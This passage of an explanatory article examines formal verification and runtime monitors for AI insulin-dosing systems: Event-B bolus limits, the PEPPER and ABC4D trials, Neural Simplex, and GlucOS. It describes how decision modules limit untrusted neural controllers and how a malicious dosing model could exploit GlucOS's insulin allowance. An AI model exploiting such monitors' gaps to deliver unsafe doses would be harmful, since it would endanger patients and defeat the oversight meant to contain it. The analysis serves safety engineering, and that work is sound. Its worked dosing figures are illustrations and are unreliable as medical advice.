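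If insulin stays active for 240 minutes and the user took 4 units an hour ago in case number 300, 3 units are still active. Because 300 is greater than 240, the guard doesn't require the software to count that case, so the model permits a suggestion 3 units too high. With four meals or snacks a day, a user would reach case 241 after about two months. The mistake may be only a transcription error in the thesis. Either way, it breaks no invariant, because the invariants require the dose to be under the maximum but not to be correct.

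The formula has a similar problem, because division in Event-B also works on whole numbers and drops the remainder. For someone who needs 1 unit per 15 g, the printed formula first divides 10 by 150, which gives zero, and then multiplies by the carbohydrate, so the dose for a 60 g meal would be zero. Multiplying first would give the correct 4.0 units. Brown ran the model in ProB, an animation tool, and reports that the calculations gave the expected results, so he may have used settings that divide evenly or a different version of the formula. A stronger invariant, such as one requiring the dose to be within 0.1 units of the exact formula, would have exposed the problem during the proof.

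### Software that changes itself

Brown and colleagues end with the harder problem of verifying AI systems that modify themselves, possibly many times. They cite a 2015 list of research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, and say that nobody yet knows whether straightforward verification tools will work on such systems.

For the dose limit, self-modification matters no more than retraining does, provided that the learning can't alter the three events or the maximum.

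Properties of the learning itself are more difficult. Suppose software may adjust a person's carbohydrate ratio by up to 30% at a time. Three successive 30% reductions would take it from 15 g per unit to about 5 g, nearly tripling the insulin for the same meal, even though each change is within the limit. To prevent this, the specification needs a fixed reference point, such as the ratio the clinician last approved. An Event-B invariant could state that every stored ratio lies within 30% of that value, and another that no case enters the case base without approval. The published model includes neither invariant, though both would fit the idea of a task model well because they don't depend on how the software chooses its adjustments.

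### From the formal model to the PEPPER software

*Safety and feasibility of the PEPPER adaptive bolus advisor and safety system*, the trial report by Avari, Leal and colleagues, describes the software that patients used but does not mention Event-B or formal verification. Clare Martin of Oxford Brookes co-wrote both the trial report and the Event-B paper, and the same EU grant paid for both. But no published account appears to connect the proofs with the PEPPER code. Brown used the specification to help write a phone prototype for the thesis, but that prototype is separate from the PEPPER software.

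Brown's model and PEPPER's standard calculator compute active insulin differently. The model counts what remains of the whole previous bolus, while the calculator counts only what remains of the part meant to correct high glucose. If someone took 4 units for a meal and 2 units as a correction, and half of each is still active, Brown's model subtracts 3 units from the next dose and the PEPPER calculator subtracts 1. Either convention may be reasonable, but proving a property of one calculation does not prove it for the other.

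The trials therefore tested a learned recommender with safety checks that had not been formally verified. They can't show whether formal verification made PEPPER safer.

### How the recommender learns from past meals

PEPPER uses case-based reasoning, a form of AI that solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one. A case has a problem, a solution and an outcome. In PEPPER, the problem is the situation around a meal, the solution is a pair of personal settings (the carbohydrate ratio and the correction factor), and the outcome is what happened to glucose afterwards. Brown's thesis describes the standard cycle, which Aamodt and Plaza published in 1994, as four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain.

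PEPPER retrieves a case by comparing the new meal with stored ones on time of day, how fast the meal will digest, physical activity, alcohol, tiredness, stress, fever, digestive illness and, for women, the menstrual cycle. A wristband counts steps over the previous ten hours, and the user enters most of the other information.

The software reuses the case by putting its two settings into the bolus formula with the current carbohydrate and glucose values, so the learned part never produces a dose directly. If the closest match is a previous dinner with a ratio of 15 g per unit, the formula gives 4 units for a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate, before any correction. The user sees the suggested dose, rounded to the nearest half unit, and accepts it or enters a different one.

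The software then revises the case using the CGM curve after the meal. If glucose went too low, the software might raise the ratio from 15 to 20, and the next similar 60 g meal would get 3 units. It uses the dose the user actually took, so it can still learn from a meal when the user ignored the advice.

A clinician had to approve each revised case before PEPPER retained it. Clinicians reviewed proposed revisions twice a week and rejected a revision if the person had eaten again or taken more insulin within five hours, if the sensor data were poor, if more than 4 units of insulin were still on board, or if the meal contained under 20 g of carbohydrate. In these situations, the glucose curve does not reliably show whether the settings were right.

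This step is essential because a bad case that gets into the case base will influence later doses. Brown's thesis warns of the same risk. Clinicians controlled the system's self-modification, which Brown and colleagues didn't know how to do by proof. Avari and colleagues say that large-scale use would require automating the review. Most of the rejection rules are simple enough to write as guards on an event that adds a case.

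### The separate safety system

PEPPER also had a safety system that worked independently of the case-based reasoning. *A Modular Safety System for an Insulin Dose Recommender* (Liu, Avari and colleagues, 2019) introduced its four modules. Eight adults who inject insulin tried the safety system for six weeks.

One module forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead and warns the user of predicted highs and lows. In the later trial, the typical (root mean square) error of the forecasts was 29 mg/dL. The default low alert was at 80 mg/dL, so with an error of that size, the module could forecast 85 and give no warning when the actual glucose would be 56. The app also had alarms based on actual CGM readings.

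Another module, for pump users only, reduces or stops the pump's basal insulin when it predicts low glucose. This keeps further insulin from making the low worse but doesn't counteract a bolus the person has already taken. For that, a carbohydrate module recommends how many grams to eat, based partly on body weight and meant to avoid raising glucose too high afterwards. The median recommendation in the trial was about 12 g. The carbohydrate module also provides a response to a negative suggestion, which the Event-B model lacks.

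The remaining module limits the bolus to the range the formula would give if the person's carbohydrate ratio or correction factor were changed by up to 30%. If a recommended dose falls outside that range, the software moves it to the nearest limit. For the person in the opening example, the settings are 15 g and 20 mg/dL per unit, so they could vary from 10.5 to 19.5 g and from 14 to 26 mg/dL. With 60 g of carbohydrate, a glucose 40 mg/dL above target and 1.5 units still active, the correct dose is 4.5 units. Changing both settings together would give a range of 3.1 to 7.1 units.

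If the recommender mistakenly proposed 45 units, this module would cut the dose to 7.1, and by the same simple arithmetic as before, the person would end up at nearly 90 mg/dL. With a fixed maximum of 10 units they would end up at 30 mg/dL, and a maximum of 50 would not reduce the dose. But the module relies on the carbohydrate entry. If the person typed 600 g instead of 60, all the module's limits would rise and only a fixed maximum would help, so a sensible device would have both the module and a fixed maximum.

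The module does the same job as bolusCalcMax, with a limit that the software recalculates for each meal, so the Event-B proof would need little change to cover it. But the settings at the centre of the 30% range must not drift as the recommender learns, and Avari and colleagues don't specify whether these are the original or revised settings.

### The PEPPER trial

Avari and colleagues ran a randomised crossover trial in London and in Girona, Spain. Each participant was to use PEPPER for 12 weeks and a standard bolus calculator for another 12, in random order, with a break of three to four weeks between them. Everybody wore a CGM throughout. Fifty-four adults, about half on insulin pumps and half on injections, completed a four-week practice period.

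The main outcome was time in range over the last 28 days of each period. The median was 62.5% with PEPPER and 58.4% with the standard calculator, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Time below 70 mg/dL was almost identical, at 2.2% and 2.3%. The two serious adverse events related to diabetes, an episode of severe hypoglycaemia at night and a mild case of diabetic ketoacidosis, both occurred during use of the standard calculator. Two events are very weak evidence about which system is safer.

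The trial provided weaker evidence than planned because it was designed to detect a difference of 10.7 percentage points with 50 participants, but only 34 completed both periods. Ten people had to stop early for lack of supplies after the pump's maker, Cellnovo, withdrew from the market. Others left because the system was complicated, with a separate handset, sensor, activity band and glucose meter to carry. A within-person analysis covered the 33 people who completed the trial and used the recommender. Their time in range rose from the practice period by 4.2 percentage points with PEPPER and by 1.2 with the standard calculator, but the difference was still not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

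The case base also started empty and had only 12 weeks to fill. PEPPER made 14,723 meal recommendations, and for the median participant, clinicians approved 46% of them for learning. PEPPER adjusted only boluses and assumed that the basal dose was already right. It gets few clean examples from people who snack often or work varying hours.

The safety system constrained 303 recommendations, a median of 5% per participant. Avari and colleagues don't report what would have happened without the limit, which might have prevented hypoglycaemia in some cases and blocked good adaptations in others. The trial also switched the recommender and the safety system on together, so it can't separate their effects. Participants felt they had low glucose more often with PEPPER, though the sensors showed no increase. The researchers suspect the extra forecast alerts gave that impression.

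### Two later trials of adaptive advice

Researchers at Imperial College London, one of the PEPPER trial sites, also developed the Advanced Bolus Calculator for Type 1 Diabetes (ABC4D), another recommender that uses case-based reasoning. *Safety and efficacy of an adaptive bolus calculator for Type 1 diabetes* (Unsworth et al., 2023) compared it with a non-adaptive calculator in a similar crossover trial. Participants, who all injected their insulin, used each calculator for 12 weeks, with a six-week break in between.

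The systematic review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that daytime time in range rose by 0.1 points with ABC4D, the adaptive calculator, and by 1.9 points with the ordinary calculator, a nonsignificant difference (p = 0.53). The analysis included only 33 people. They accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's meal doses, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, and reduced ABC4D's recommended doses by more.

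Unsworth and colleagues concluded that ABC4D was safe and that participants' reluctance to follow it had limited its effect. That is plausible, but participants may also have been right to refuse some of the doses. The trial found the recommender safe when used by a person who could overrule it. The same was true of PEPPER, where the median participant accepted 87% of the advice and typically changed the dose by 1.5 units when rejecting it. These results don't carry over to a pump that delivers the same recommendations automatically, because no one would review each dose first.

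*A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (2025) describes a trial of a different system, in which adaptive advice did improve glucose control. The software updated both basal and mealtime doses once a week. In the 12-week trial of 84 adults, average HbA1c, a blood measure of glucose over the previous two to three months, fell from 8.6% to 8.1% with the system and from 8.6% to 8.5% with a non-adaptive calculator. The estimated benefit was 0.40 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.75), and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia. These participants began with poorer control than those in the PEPPER trial, whose median HbA1c was 7.7%, so they had more room to improve. Unlike PEPPER, the software could also correct a wrong basal dose.

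## Neural Simplex, which switches from a neural network to a trusted controller

In the PEPPER and ABC4D trials, people could refuse a dose they didn't trust. An automated pump adjusts insulin every few minutes, even while its user is asleep, so software has to reject unsafe doses instead. Simplex is an early design for this kind of runtime assurance. Sha and colleagues described it in the 1990s as a way to upgrade control software safely on a running system.

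Fighter aircraft use a related idea. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in 2016. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed only a recovery manoeuvre and a rule for when to start it, not a model of the pilot.

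### The recoverable region

A Simplex system has an advanced controller, which performs well but is unverified, and a baseline controller, which is simple and trusted but may perform poorly. A decision module checks each action the advanced controller proposes and switches to the baseline controller if the action is unsafe. In an insulin pump, the advanced controller could be a neural network, and the baseline controller could stop the pump.

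Knowing when to switch is difficult because the baseline controller can't rescue the system from every state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet, but braking can't prevent the crash. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the baseline controller can still keep the system safe.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this region mathematically. Let f(s, a) be the state one time step after the system takes action a in state s, and let β(s) be the baseline controller's action in state s. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and satisfies:

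s ∈ R ⇒ f(s, β(s)) ∈ R

The baseline controller keeps the system in the recoverable region R once it is there. One of Phan and colleagues' examples is a small rover whose baseline controller brakes. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, with a maximum deceleration of 1.6 m/s², the rover needs 0.8² ÷ (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 m to stop. They add a safety gap of 0.2 m and another 0.01 m for obstacles that stick out between two sensors. At top speed, the rover is therefore in R if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away.

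Before each action, the decision module computes the next state, f(s, a). If that state is in R, the module accepts the action, and otherwise it applies β(s). Safety follows by induction. Suppose the system is in R. If the module accepts the action, the next state is in R because the module checked it. If the module rejects the action, the next state is in R because R is defined so that β(s) keeps the system there. A system that starts in R therefore never leaves it and never becomes unsafe.

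This proof doesn't depend on how the advanced controller chose its action, so engineers can treat that controller as a black box. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the verification doesn't get harder as the controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the controller changes. They still want some confidence in the advanced controller. If a random number generator proposed the insulin doses, for example, the pump wouldn't overdose the patient but would be switched off much of the time.

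The proof assumes that the software knows the current state and that f correctly describes what happens next. For the rover, f is elementary physics, but for a person it is a patient model, a set of equations that predict how the body responds to insulin.

### Why the current glucose reading is not enough

In a simplified example, a person has a glucose of 110 mg/dL, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 40 mg/dL. There are no meals, and the person's basal insulin needs are covered separately, so glucose stays level unless extra insulin is active. The safety condition is that glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL.

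If a person has 1 unit of insulin on board, their glucose is heading for 110 − 40 = 70, which is just acceptable. With 3 units, it is heading for 110 − 120 = −10. The arithmetic would break down before glucose fell that far, but the person would be in serious danger. It is already too late for stopping the pump to help, and only carbohydrate or glucagon will.

The glucose monitor shows 110 in both cases. A decision module that stopped the pump at a reading of 80 would treat the two cases identically, and it would act too late in the second. If the 3 units went in only a few minutes ago, the trend may be flat as well. The decision module therefore has to include insulin on board in the state. In this simple model, the recoverable region consists of the states that satisfy:

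glucose − 40 × insulin on board ≥ 70

Suppose glucose is 190 and the 2 units of insulin on board are expected to lower it to 110. If the network proposes another 0.5 units, which would lower glucose to 90, the decision module accepts the dose. If the network proposes 2 units, which would lower glucose to 30, the module rejects the dose and delivers nothing. A dose of 1 unit would have been within the limit, which is why some systems, such as GlucOS, reduce the dose instead of switching controllers.

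If a baseline controller can only give insulin, the best it can do against low glucose is stop the pump. But a real pump also supplies basal insulin, and without it glucose rises and the person eventually develops ketoacidosis. In the original Simplex design, the baseline controller stayed in control until someone manually re-enabled the advanced controller. If an insulin pump did this overnight, it would replace the danger of low glucose with the danger of high glucose and ketoacidosis.

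### Switching back and retraining

Neural Simplex returns control to the network automatically. The condition for returning must guarantee that the network's next action is recoverable. Phan and colleagues make the condition stricter to avoid frequent switching. For insulin, the software simulates the next ten time steps with the network in control, and returns control only if the network wouldn't trigger another switch to the trusted controller in that time.

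Neural Simplex also retrains the network during operation. While the baseline controller is in charge, the network continues to propose actions, but the system does not carry them out. The software instead simulates each action for one time step and scores it, with a large penalty if the action would take the system out of the recoverable region. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts a network to increase its score, then updates the weights, and the safety proof still holds after this retraining.

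A simpler method would be to replace each bad proposal with a safe action and train the network on the replacement. Phan and colleagues compared this method with penalties on a standard control problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and then tested the trained networks without a decision module. The networks trained on replacement actions made an unrecoverable proposal in all 1,000 test runs, while the networks trained with penalties made none. If a safety filter hides a network's mistakes during training, the network may never learn to avoid them.

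### The artificial-pancreas experiment

Phan and colleagues also tried Neural Simplex on simulated control of basal insulin, without meals. Their patient model has three equations:

G′ = −p₁G − p₂I + p₃

I′ = −kₑI + (kₐ/V)x

x′ = −kₐx + u

Here, G is how far glucose is above a target of 7.8 mmol/L (140 mg/dL), I is the concentration of insulin in the blood, x is the insulin still under the skin, and u is the pump's delivery rate. A dash (′) means the rate of change, and the other letters are patient-specific constants. Insulin from the pump collects under the skin, passes into the blood and lowers glucose. Together, x and I stand in for insulin on board.

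A state is unsafe if glucose is below 4 mmol/L (72 mg/dL). The baseline controller sets u to zero, which turns the pump off. To find out whether a state is recoverable, the software simulates the patient with the pump off until glucose starts to rise, and checks that it hasn't fallen below the limit. Stopping at the first rise can miss a later fall, because in these equations glucose can be rising while a large recent dose is still under the skin.

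The researchers undertrained the network so that it would make mistakes, then ran the whole system 10,000 times from random starting states. The decision module had to switch in 250 of the first 400 runs and never afterwards. They then tested the network alone, before and after retraining, on the same 1,000 starting states. Each run ended after 500 time steps or at the first unrecoverable action.

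| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unrecoverable action | 1,000 | 0 |
| Average length of a run, in time steps | 217 | 500 |
| Average total score | 824 | 2,402 |

The total score nearly tripled, mainly because the runs lasted longer. The score per time step rose from about 3.8 to 4.8. The paper also reports only 61 updates to the network. This is hard to reconcile with the 250 runs that switched to the baseline controller, since the method is supposed to update the network at every time step under that controller.

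The rover experiment is a fairer test of retraining than one that starts with a network that fails every test, because the rover's network had already trained for 5 million time steps. After about 71,000 updates, the number of runs with an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8 in 1,000, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. By comparison, another 3 million steps of ordinary training reduced the runs with an unrecoverable action only to 78 and raised the number that reached the target only to 879. Retraining on the situations that cause trouble therefore seems efficient, at least on the single obstacle course tested.

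The insulin experiment is weak evidence about real patients because the same equations simulated the patient and predicted the patient's response, which made the predictions exact. The software could also read I and x directly, although a glucose monitor measures neither. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that reconstructing a hidden state from past data is error-prone, and they leave differences between the model and reality to future work.

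### Proving that a baseline controller is safe

Switching the pump off takes little verification, but a baseline controller that could run all night has to prevent high glucose as well. Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, verified a simple controller of this kind. It chooses one of five fixed insulin rates according to the latest glucose reading. They tried two sets of rates, for which the paper gives no unit:

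| Glucose reading (mg/dL) | Strategy I | Strategy II |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 to 120 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 120 to 180 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 180 to 300 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Above 300 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The controller returns to a lower rate only when the reading is 5 mg/dL below the threshold, so that small fluctuations don't make it switch repeatedly.

The patient is simulated with the Dalla Man model, which has ten variables for glucose and insulin in different parts of the body. The FDA accepts this model as a replacement for animal trials. In the scenario, the person starts with a glucose between 120 and 160 mg/dL and eats between 50 and 90 g of carbohydrate. The controller runs for 12 hours and makes a decision every five minutes, 144 in all. Each glucose reading can be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL in either direction.

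Reachability analysis covers all the possible meals, starting values and sequences of sensor errors together, whereas a simulation has to pick one of each. A tool called Flow* computes a set that contains every state the patient could be in over the next five minutes. If glucose could then be anywhere from 112 to 125, sensor error could put the reading anywhere from 102 to 135. The controller might therefore choose either of two rates, so the tool follows both. To limit the number of sets, it merges those for the same moment into one larger set. Computing the whole night took around four or five minutes.

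For Strategy I, the analysis proved that glucose never falls below 70 but couldn't prove that it stays below 300. None of the simulations went above 300, so the computed sets may have been too wide. For Strategy II, the analysis proved both limits, even with sensor errors. Neither strategy satisfied a third requirement, that glucose be between 70 and 180 for the last two hours before waking. Chen and colleagues left open the problem of finding rates that meet all three.

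They offered the controller as a benchmark for verification tools, not for use in patients or in a Simplex system. To serve as the baseline controller, it would need a proof that starts from every state in which the decision module might hand over control. The published scenario gives a range for starting glucose but none for insulin on board, and it leaves out meal boluses. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a night when the network delivers 3 units too much insulin and the baseline controller then takes over.

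The proof also uses a single published set of patient constants, so it covers a range of dinners without accounting for differences between people. The model omits exercise and the hormones that raise glucose when it gets too low. Chen and colleagues also simplified the meal equations. Their curve for glucose entering the blood peaks at about 0.10 for each gram eaten and can differ from the original by about 0.03, or 30% of that peak. They argue that the original equations are themselves only fitted to laboratory measurements. That is reasonable, but the proof still doesn't strictly apply to the original meal model.

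When a controller is too complicated for this kind of proof, engineers can search for failures instead. Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues did this in *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas* for an overnight controller that accounts for insulin on board, using the same patient model. Their tool scores each simulated night by its margin from breaking a requirement. If glucose must stay above 70, a night with a low of 85 scores 15, and a night with a low of 62 scores −8. The tool then varies about 130 inputs, including meal sizes, bolus timing and the error in each sensor reading, to push the score below zero.

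Chen and colleagues report that the search found violations of three of about six requirements for this controller, but no prolonged high or low glucose. Another search tested software that shuts off a pump when it predicts low glucose. Researchers had already tried this software on outpatients. The search found patterns of sensor error that caused wrong predictions and prevented the shutoff. Such a search can find dangerous cases but can't show that none remain.

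### Monitors that run on the device

The decision module must be correct and run on a small device with limited memory. In *Simplex Architecture Meets RTLola*, Finkbeiner, Schmidt and Schwenger propose writing the module in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data, which are series of values over time such as glucose readings or doses. The engineer defines new streams by formulas and adds triggers, which are conditions that call for a response. Before anyone uses the device, a tool calculates the most memory the monitor can need.

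Their example for an artificial pancreas computes the change between consecutive glucose readings and has three triggers:

- The controller gives insulin although glucose is already too low.
- The controller gives insulin although glucose has been falling quickly, on average, over the last 30 minutes.
- Glucose is high and has risen sharply over 10 minutes, and the controller has given no insulin in that time.

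A baseline controller that gives no insulin can't fix the problem in the third trigger, so that trigger only produces a warning.

These rules would miss the dangerous case in the earlier example, where glucose is 110, 3 units have just gone in, and the network proposes another 0.5. The reading isn't low and glucose hasn't started to fall, so no trigger fires. Finkbeiner and colleagues meant the rules as an illustration, and an engineer could improve them by adding a stream for insulin on board. If doses are given every five minutes and act for four hours, the monitor would have to store only the last 48 to calculate it. A new trigger could then reject any dose that would take the person out of the recoverable region.

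### How good does the patient model have to be?

All of these proofs concern a model of the patient. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) calls the difference between such models and the real world the "reality gap". Hobbs and colleagues state that a safety guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model.

In the example, the decision module assumes that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, but exercise can make people more sensitive to insulin. If the true figure after an afternoon of football is 60, someone with a glucose of 110 and 1 unit on board is heading for 50. The decision module would classify this state as recoverable, and every step of the proof would still be correct.

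*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defends proofs of this kind. It argues that safety-critical AI systems should have a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification under that model. The paper is mostly about much more powerful AI, but the insulin example has the same parts. The patient model is the world model, and the specification is that glucose stays above 70.

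They rank world models from level 0, where the assumptions are hidden in the training data, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and needs no model. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, and a shield with a learned patient model belongs roughly there. The Dalla Man model is closer to level 3, which covers causal models that experts have checked. The maximum bolus in the Event-B model is at level 5 because the limit on the stored dose holds however the patient's body behaves, but this is a much weaker property than a limit on glucose.

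Dalrymple and colleagues expect the objection that the world is too complicated to model, and they answer in part that a model can include its own uncertainty. In the example, the decision module could accept only doses that are safe for every sensitivity between 30 and 60. At a glucose of 110, it would then permit 0.67 units on board instead of 1, and at 190 it would permit 2 instead of 3. This protects the person after football, but on an ordinary day they get less insulin than they could safely take and spend more time with high glucose. A very wide range would make the pump nearly useless.

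They also suggest a way to account for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 144 decisions a night and an ε of 0.1%, this lower bound is only 87%. An ε of 0.01% raises it to 98.6%, which still allows the property to fail on about five nights a year. The real risk could be much lower, because an error in the model doesn't always lead to low glucose. But the formula is only useful if someone can estimate ε, and none of the insulin studies described here does.

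Another of their answers is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is probably their best argument for insulin. A diabetes specialist can disagree with "one unit never lowers this patient's glucose by more than 60 mg/dL", but an assumption buried in a network's training data is much harder to find and dispute. They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That argument doesn't help here, because an insulin recommender can kill someone through an ordinary mistake.

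Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that engineers can only make estimates about the physical world. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers used formal verification to check its software for internal bugs, but they didn't prove that it would land. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

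Dickson considers biology especially hard. He says that to predict precisely what a new virus would do, researchers would have to simulate a whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, the state of the art was a simulation of one very simple cell for 20 minutes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says proposals of this kind require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

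This argument is much weaker for insulin than for viruses. The decision module needs only an upper limit on how far the active insulin can lower glucose, not a precise prediction of glucose or a simulation of cells. Researchers can test a proposed limit against patient data, because glucose monitors produce a reading every five minutes. A commenter on Dickson's essay made a similar objection, that he attacks the idea of simulating whole bodies when the actual proposals concern narrower properties, such as a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens.

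Dickson's point about initial conditions is harder to answer. Even a perfect model gives wrong predictions if it starts from the wrong state, and insulin on board is only an estimate. If the software estimates 1 unit and the true amount is 1.5, the person with a glucose of 110 is heading for 50, not 70. This has the same effect as an error in sensitivity, and it could occur on any day when insulin absorbs more slowly than the software assumes. Dickson also predicts that formal methods will at best give guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. That fairly describes the result by Chen and colleagues, which covers 12 hours and a simplified meal.

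Other defenders of formal verification have replied that AI will soon make proofs easy to produce. Proofs could then cover more virtual patients and more scenarios, but they can't establish how sensitive a particular person is to insulin after exercise.

For insulin, the proof is useful if its assumptions are cautious and somebody checks them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that people be able to audit or monitor a world model while the system runs, and a pump could do some of this automatically. Suppose glucose is 190 mg/dL, 1 unit of insulin is still active, and the model assumes that a unit lowers glucose by at most 60 mg/dL. Glucose should then fall no lower than 130. If the glucose monitor later shows 100 and the pump has delivered no more insulin, at least one assumption is wrong, even if both readings were off by 10 mg/dL. The pump can then stop delivering insulin and warn the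 person while there is still time to eat.

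## GlucOS, which puts a verified limit on any insulin-dosing model

Neural Simplex checks whether an insulin dose is safe by simulating the patient. GlucOS, an insulin delivery system from the University of California, Davis, limits its learned model with a simpler calculation that doesn't forecast glucose. It also compares how far glucose has fallen with how far it should have fallen, and stops automated dosing if the gap is too large. Venugopalan and colleagues built GlucOS as an iPhone app and proved properties of its most critical functions. One person has used it for automated dosing since November 2023.

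The researchers designed GlucOS so that people could safely use any dosing model, even a faulty or malicious one. Dosing software can be hard to check even without a neural network. The main dosing function of OpenAPS, an open-source system, has 1,192 lines of JavaScript, 63 inputs and settings, and 90 branch statements. GlucOS limits any model's doses with 25 lines of verified code in Swift, Apple's programming language.

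### Two controllers and a running total

GlucOS runs two controllers side by side. The predictive one is a neural network that detects meals and gives insulin before glucose has risen far. The other, called the reactive safe model, is a PID controller, a standard type of feedback controller. It uses only glucose readings and the pump's records. Because it responds only after glucose rises, it delivers insulin for a meal late.

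Every five minutes, each controller calculates a pump rate for the next half-hour. The software then works out how much more insulin the network has delivered over the past three hours than the reactive controller would have. The limit on this excess is three hours' worth of the person's basal insulin. If the network's new rate would keep the excess within the limit, the pump uses that rate. Otherwise, the software lowers the rate enough to stay within the limit.

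For someone whose basal rate is 1 unit an hour, the allowance is 3 units. Suppose the network has already added 2.6 units to the reactive controller's doses. For the next half hour, the reactive controller proposes 1 unit an hour, or 0.5 units in total, and the network proposes 3 units an hour, or 1.5 units in total. The network's dose is 1 unit larger, but only 0.4 units of the allowance remain, so the software adds 0.4 units to the reactive controller's 0.5 and sets the pump to 1.8 units an hour. A lower limit similarly stops the network from withholding too much insulin.

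The limit assumes that all correct dosing algorithms deliver the same total amount of insulin over a long enough period, such as the time needed to digest a meal and absorb the insulin for it. A meal with 60 g of carbohydrate needs 4 units at 15 g per unit, whether the insulin is delivered before the meal or an hour after it. If that is right, the limit only has to let a predictive model deliver insulin early.

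The idea seems roughly true. Two controllers with different glucose targets will give different total amounts of insulin, but the difference doesn't keep growing. If one unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, moving a person from 140 to 120 takes half a unit once, and holding them there takes little more than the usual basal supply. A wrong setting does more damage. If the reactive controller's insulin sensitivity setting is too low for the person, the controller gives too much insulin, and the network's allowance is added to that.

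The allowance can also be too small to be useful. A 90 g dinner needs 6 units, but the network can deliver only 3 ahead of the reactive controller.

### If the predicted meal never comes

If the network predicts dinner and delivers its full 3 units but the person doesn't eat, the reactive controller can compensate by giving nothing for three hours. Venugopalan and colleagues point out that the body produces glucose all the time, which is why people need basal insulin. The 3 extra units replace the 3 basal units the controller would have delivered in those hours, so the total dose is still correct.

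The timing is still wrong, because basal insulin from before the mistake continues to act after the pump stops. In a simplified calculation, insulin acts evenly over four hours and one unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. After three hours, 2.25 of the 3 extra units have acted. The withheld basal insulin would have contributed only about 1.1 units by then, so about 1.1 units too much have acted, enough to lower glucose by about 45 mg/dL.

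Glucose is therefore about 45 mg/dL lower than it should be. Someone who started at 140 would be at 95, but someone who started at 110 would be at 65, which is hypoglycaemia. If the pump had kept delivering the normal basal rate, all 3 extra units would eventually have lowered glucose by 120 mg/dL. The limit makes a false prediction much less dangerous, but someone already near the bottom of the range would still need to eat something.

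A malicious model could use the allowance again once the first 3 units were more than three hours old. By then, the reactive controller should have cut its proposals to zero, because it accounts for insulin on board. The pump could then deliver at most 3 units in any three hours, the same as the person's normal basal supply. The model could keep glucose lower than it should be but couldn't push it down indefinitely. A separate rule sets the basal rate to zero whenever current or predicted glucose reaches a shut-off threshold.

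The GlucOS proof establishes that the network's extra insulin stays within the allowance. It doesn't prove anything about glucose, so the claim that this amount is safe rests on an argument about physiology. The argument in the previous paragraph no longer works when a person needs less than their normal basal supply, as may happen during exercise.

### The biological invariant

Insulin sensitivity can rise suddenly during exercise, or when a pump's insertion site hits a vein and the insulin goes straight into the blood. Venugopalan and colleagues therefore added what they call a biological invariant:

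calculated change in glucose − actual change in glucose ≤ 30 mg/dL

Both changes cover the same 30 minutes. The paper's appendix defines the actual change as the later value minus the earlier one, so a fall is negative. If the software calculates a fall of 20 mg/dL and glucose actually falls by 55, the left-hand side is −20 − (−55) = 35, which is over the threshold, so GlucOS stops automated insulin. The main text calls both quantities "drops", but the appendix has the right convention, because treating drops as positive numbers would give 20 − 55 = −35 and this dangerous fall would pass the check.

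GlucOS resumes automated dosing if the condition holds again within two hours. Otherwise, it alerts the user and switches to manual dosing. It does nothing when glucose is higher than calculated, because the person may have eaten.

A change in glucose can be dangerous without being fast enough to break the invariant. For someone with a basal rate of 1 unit an hour and a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit, half an hour of basal insulin lowers glucose by 20 mg/dL, and the body's own glucose production raises it by the same amount. Suppose jogging doubles the effect of the insulin. Glucose then falls by 20 mg/dL every half-hour, although the software predicts no change. Each drop is within the threshold, so glucose could go from 110 to 70 mg/dL in an hour without breaking the invariant.

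GlucOS has other defences against a slow fall like this. The reactive controller cuts insulin as glucose drops, though insulin already delivered keeps acting. The app also fits a straight line to the last 20 minutes of readings, extends it by 15 minutes and alerts the user if the line crosses the low-glucose threshold. In this example, the alert would come at about 80 mg/dL, in time for the person to eat.

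### A formula that doesn't add up

The phone can't measure true glucose or know exactly how much insulin the pump delivered. Venugopalan and colleagues therefore derive a second condition, which uses only recorded values and allows for measurement error. They begin with the calculated change in glucose:

calculated change = S × (B·Δt − ΔIOB + ΣI)

Here, S is insulin sensitivity, B is the basal rate, Δt is the 30-minute window, ΔIOB is the change in insulin on board, and ΣI is the insulin delivered during the window.

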